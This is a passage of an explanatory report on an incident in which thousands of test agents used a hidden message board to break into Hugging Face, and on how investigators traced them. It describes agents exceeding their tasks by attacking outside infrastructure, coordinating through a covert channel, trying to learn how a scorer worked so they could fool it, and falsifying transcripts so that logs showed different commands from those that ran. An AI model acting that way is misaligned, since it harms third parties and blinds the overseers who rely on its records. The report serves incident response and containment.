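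The contents of the store were better evidence. The part that held the main board had about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a first look that less than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. Someone could probably have found the problem by counting new folders or looking at a few hundred random entries, without knowing who was supposed to work with whom.

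Airlock, the containment system described earlier, would have had the same blind spot unless its trusted programs also carried the traffic to the store.

### Which records identified the agents involved?

OpenAI first searched the transcripts for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address, and gave the outside investigators the roughly 285 transcripts it found. It later searched for the board's location in the store and found 1,196 transcripts. The two sets overlap and total about 1,300 transcripts, so the first search must have missed roughly 1,000 agents that had used the board.

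An agent can help another agent break in by answering a question on the board, without doing anything that looks like an attack. Responders who search only for harmful actions will miss the agent that answered, so they also need a record of everyone who read from or wrote to the board. A search for board use alone could miss agents too, since about 100 transcripts appeared only in the first set.

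Wijk and colleagues also checked whether their set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many of the transcripts had gaps, so the set recorded only a little over 90% of what agents did there. A company could use the same check after an incident, but it wouldn't reveal other channels, such as the outside services that some agents used to exchange files.

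The transcripts had gaps and also didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct approximate times. This would make it hard to tell whether an agent had read something before or after it became tainted.

The agents had also falsified parts of the record. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked out how to make the record show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain such falsifications. All the known cases were small tests. They were possible because the agents had access to the software that ran their commands. Preventing an agent from editing the log isn't enough if the agent can control what the logging software receives.

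Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which Willison (2026) lists as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reconstructs the attack from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's count of about 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face could use those logs to see what had happened to its systems, but tracing the messages to individual agents required OpenAI's transcripts.

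### Where the accounts differ

The two August reports give different start times for the new board. OpenAI puts the first message at 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues say the main board began at about 23:00. They say its founder had discovered how to create folders seven hours before it asked for help, so OpenAI's time may refer to the founder's first test folder. A smaller board that used another method was already active by 17:00.

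OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, a language model classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers didn't check these classifications in detail and say the two motives were often hard to separate.

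The disagreement about the transcripts matters more for containment. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the monitors use logs separate from those transcripts, but anyone relying on the monitors needs to know whether they do.

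The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received no payment except free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents built on that model had taken part in the attack. Their work didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or anything after 13 July, so the account of the alerts and the shutdown comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

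OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI is making the claim with hindsight about a known case. Another alert also might not have been enough, given what happened on 27 June. Under a new OpenAI rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which is more relevant to that failure.

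### How similar is this to an attack on a company's agents?

The test combined conditions that few companies would have. Thousands of agents ran on the same model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. Their job was to hack software, many had impossible tasks, and the usual safeguards were off. The count of 700 attackers is therefore weak evidence of how many of a company's agents would join an attack. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions from its products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside their task.

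Containment was also easier because OpenAI could stop the whole test without interrupting a service for customers, so it didn't have to separate tainted work from unaffected work that couldn't wait. The incident therefore provides almost no evidence about narrow containment.

The agents belonged to the attacking side and got into Hugging Face from outside, through its data-processing software. Unlike in the invoice example, nobody hijacked a company's own agents.

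The hidden channel is the part of the incident most likely to recur elsewhere. The six invoice agents share a ledger, and they may also share a message queue, a document store or a software cache. The company can test for hidden channels by having the invoice reader leave a harmless marker word in every service it can reach, including as the name of a file that doesn't exist. If the payer can find the word in a service, the company should add that service to its dependency map and log what reads from it.
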